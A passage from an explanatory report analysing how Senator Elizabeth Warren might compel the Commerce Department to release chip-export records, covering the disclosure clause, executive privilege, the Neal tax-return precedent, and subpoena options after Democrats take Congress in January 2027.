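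Warren responds that Congress made an exception for export records in the disclosure clause. The objection would no longer apply if she repeated the demand as chair.

Commerce could accept that the clause applies but argue that the Constitution limits how Congress can use it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made a similar argument in 2019, after Richard Neal, then chair of the House Ways and Means Committee, asked for Trump's tax returns. A federal statute says the Treasury "shall furnish" returns when that chair asks for them. According to a summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *OLC Opinions*, the office acknowledged that the statute did not require Neal to state a purpose but advised the Treasury not to comply. It reasoned that Congress could not let a committee compel disclosure without a legitimate legislative purpose, and it did not believe the one Neal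 gave.

The office reversed itself in 2021, under President Biden, and the courts let the committee have the returns. The Treasury handed them over in November 2022, more than three and a half years after Neal's request. Warren has a stronger case for a legislative purpose, because she asked for records about how an agency applied a regulation her committee oversees, not about a president's finances. But Neal chaired his committee and relied on an apparently mandatory statute, and he still had to wait for a new administration and several court decisions.

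The president could claim executive privilege despite the disclosure clause. The claim would best fit Warren's sixth request, which covers drafts and internal assessments. It would be hard to extend to a foundry's quarterly report, which contains facts from a company rather than advice to government officials.

The privilege also has limits. George Washington's cabinet decided in 1792 that the president should refuse Congress only papers whose release would injure the public. Fisher stresses that injury to the president or his associates was not enough. Commerce could argue that officials would be less candid in writing if senators might read their drafts. That would be a real harm, but Warren could reply that BIS has since finished rewriting the foundry rule, so releasing the drafts would not disrupt a pending decision. If Commerce removed the advice from a document, she could still ask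 for the facts in it.

Commerce might say that releasing files from an open investigation of TSMC or another company would expose witnesses or warn a suspect. The disclosure clause has no exception for investigations, and Fisher writes that legislative needs can override the wish to protect such information. Most of what Warren requested, including routine reports and letters to the industry, exists independently of any investigation.

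Commerce would have a better argument for withholding records if BIS formally charged a company, because Congress may not interfere with a case that an agency is deciding. Even then, the department could provide the underlying records without letting senators influence the outcome. The two sides could agree to let staff read sensitive files in a closed room, or to let BIS hold back a few documents until the case was over.

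### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* reported the next day. Warren already leads the Banking Committee's Democrats, and Politico described her as "poised to take over the Banking panel next year", as quoted in Political Wire's *Elizabeth Warren Gears Up to Take On Wall Street* (2026). She is not chair yet, and the majority party chooses its chairs through seniority, party rules and internal votes.

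Even as chair, Warren would need either the new ranking member's agreement or a majority vote to issue a subpoena under the current rules. Democrats could win that vote without Republican help if they stayed united. The committee has to readopt its rules in each new Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), and it could change this one. But chairs from both parties have used the same rules. They date from February 2021, when the Democrat Sherrod Brown had them printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Rules of Procedure* (2021), and Scott kept them in 2025.

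Warren would probably begin by sending the demand again, as McCaul did. Other Democrats have already started doing this. On November 5 Senator Richard Blumenthal, the incoming chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to companies and agencies that had not cooperated with his inquiries while he was in the minority. His office said he had given them until January 4, 2027, before the subcommittee considered "alternative measures". As chair, he could issue a subpoena without a vote after notifying the ranking member, so he could act faster than Warren if he took an interest in the chip records.

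The House offers another quick route because most House chairs can issue subpoenas on their own, according to Jenner & Block. Meeks, who joined Warren's demand about the H200, is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If he becomes chair, he could request the foundry records under the same disclosure clause and subpoena them if Kessler did not provide them.

The new majority could also vote to publish confidential material that the committee receives. Members might follow McCaul's example and publish only totals, such as how many license applications foundries filed for Malaysia and Singapore after May 2025.
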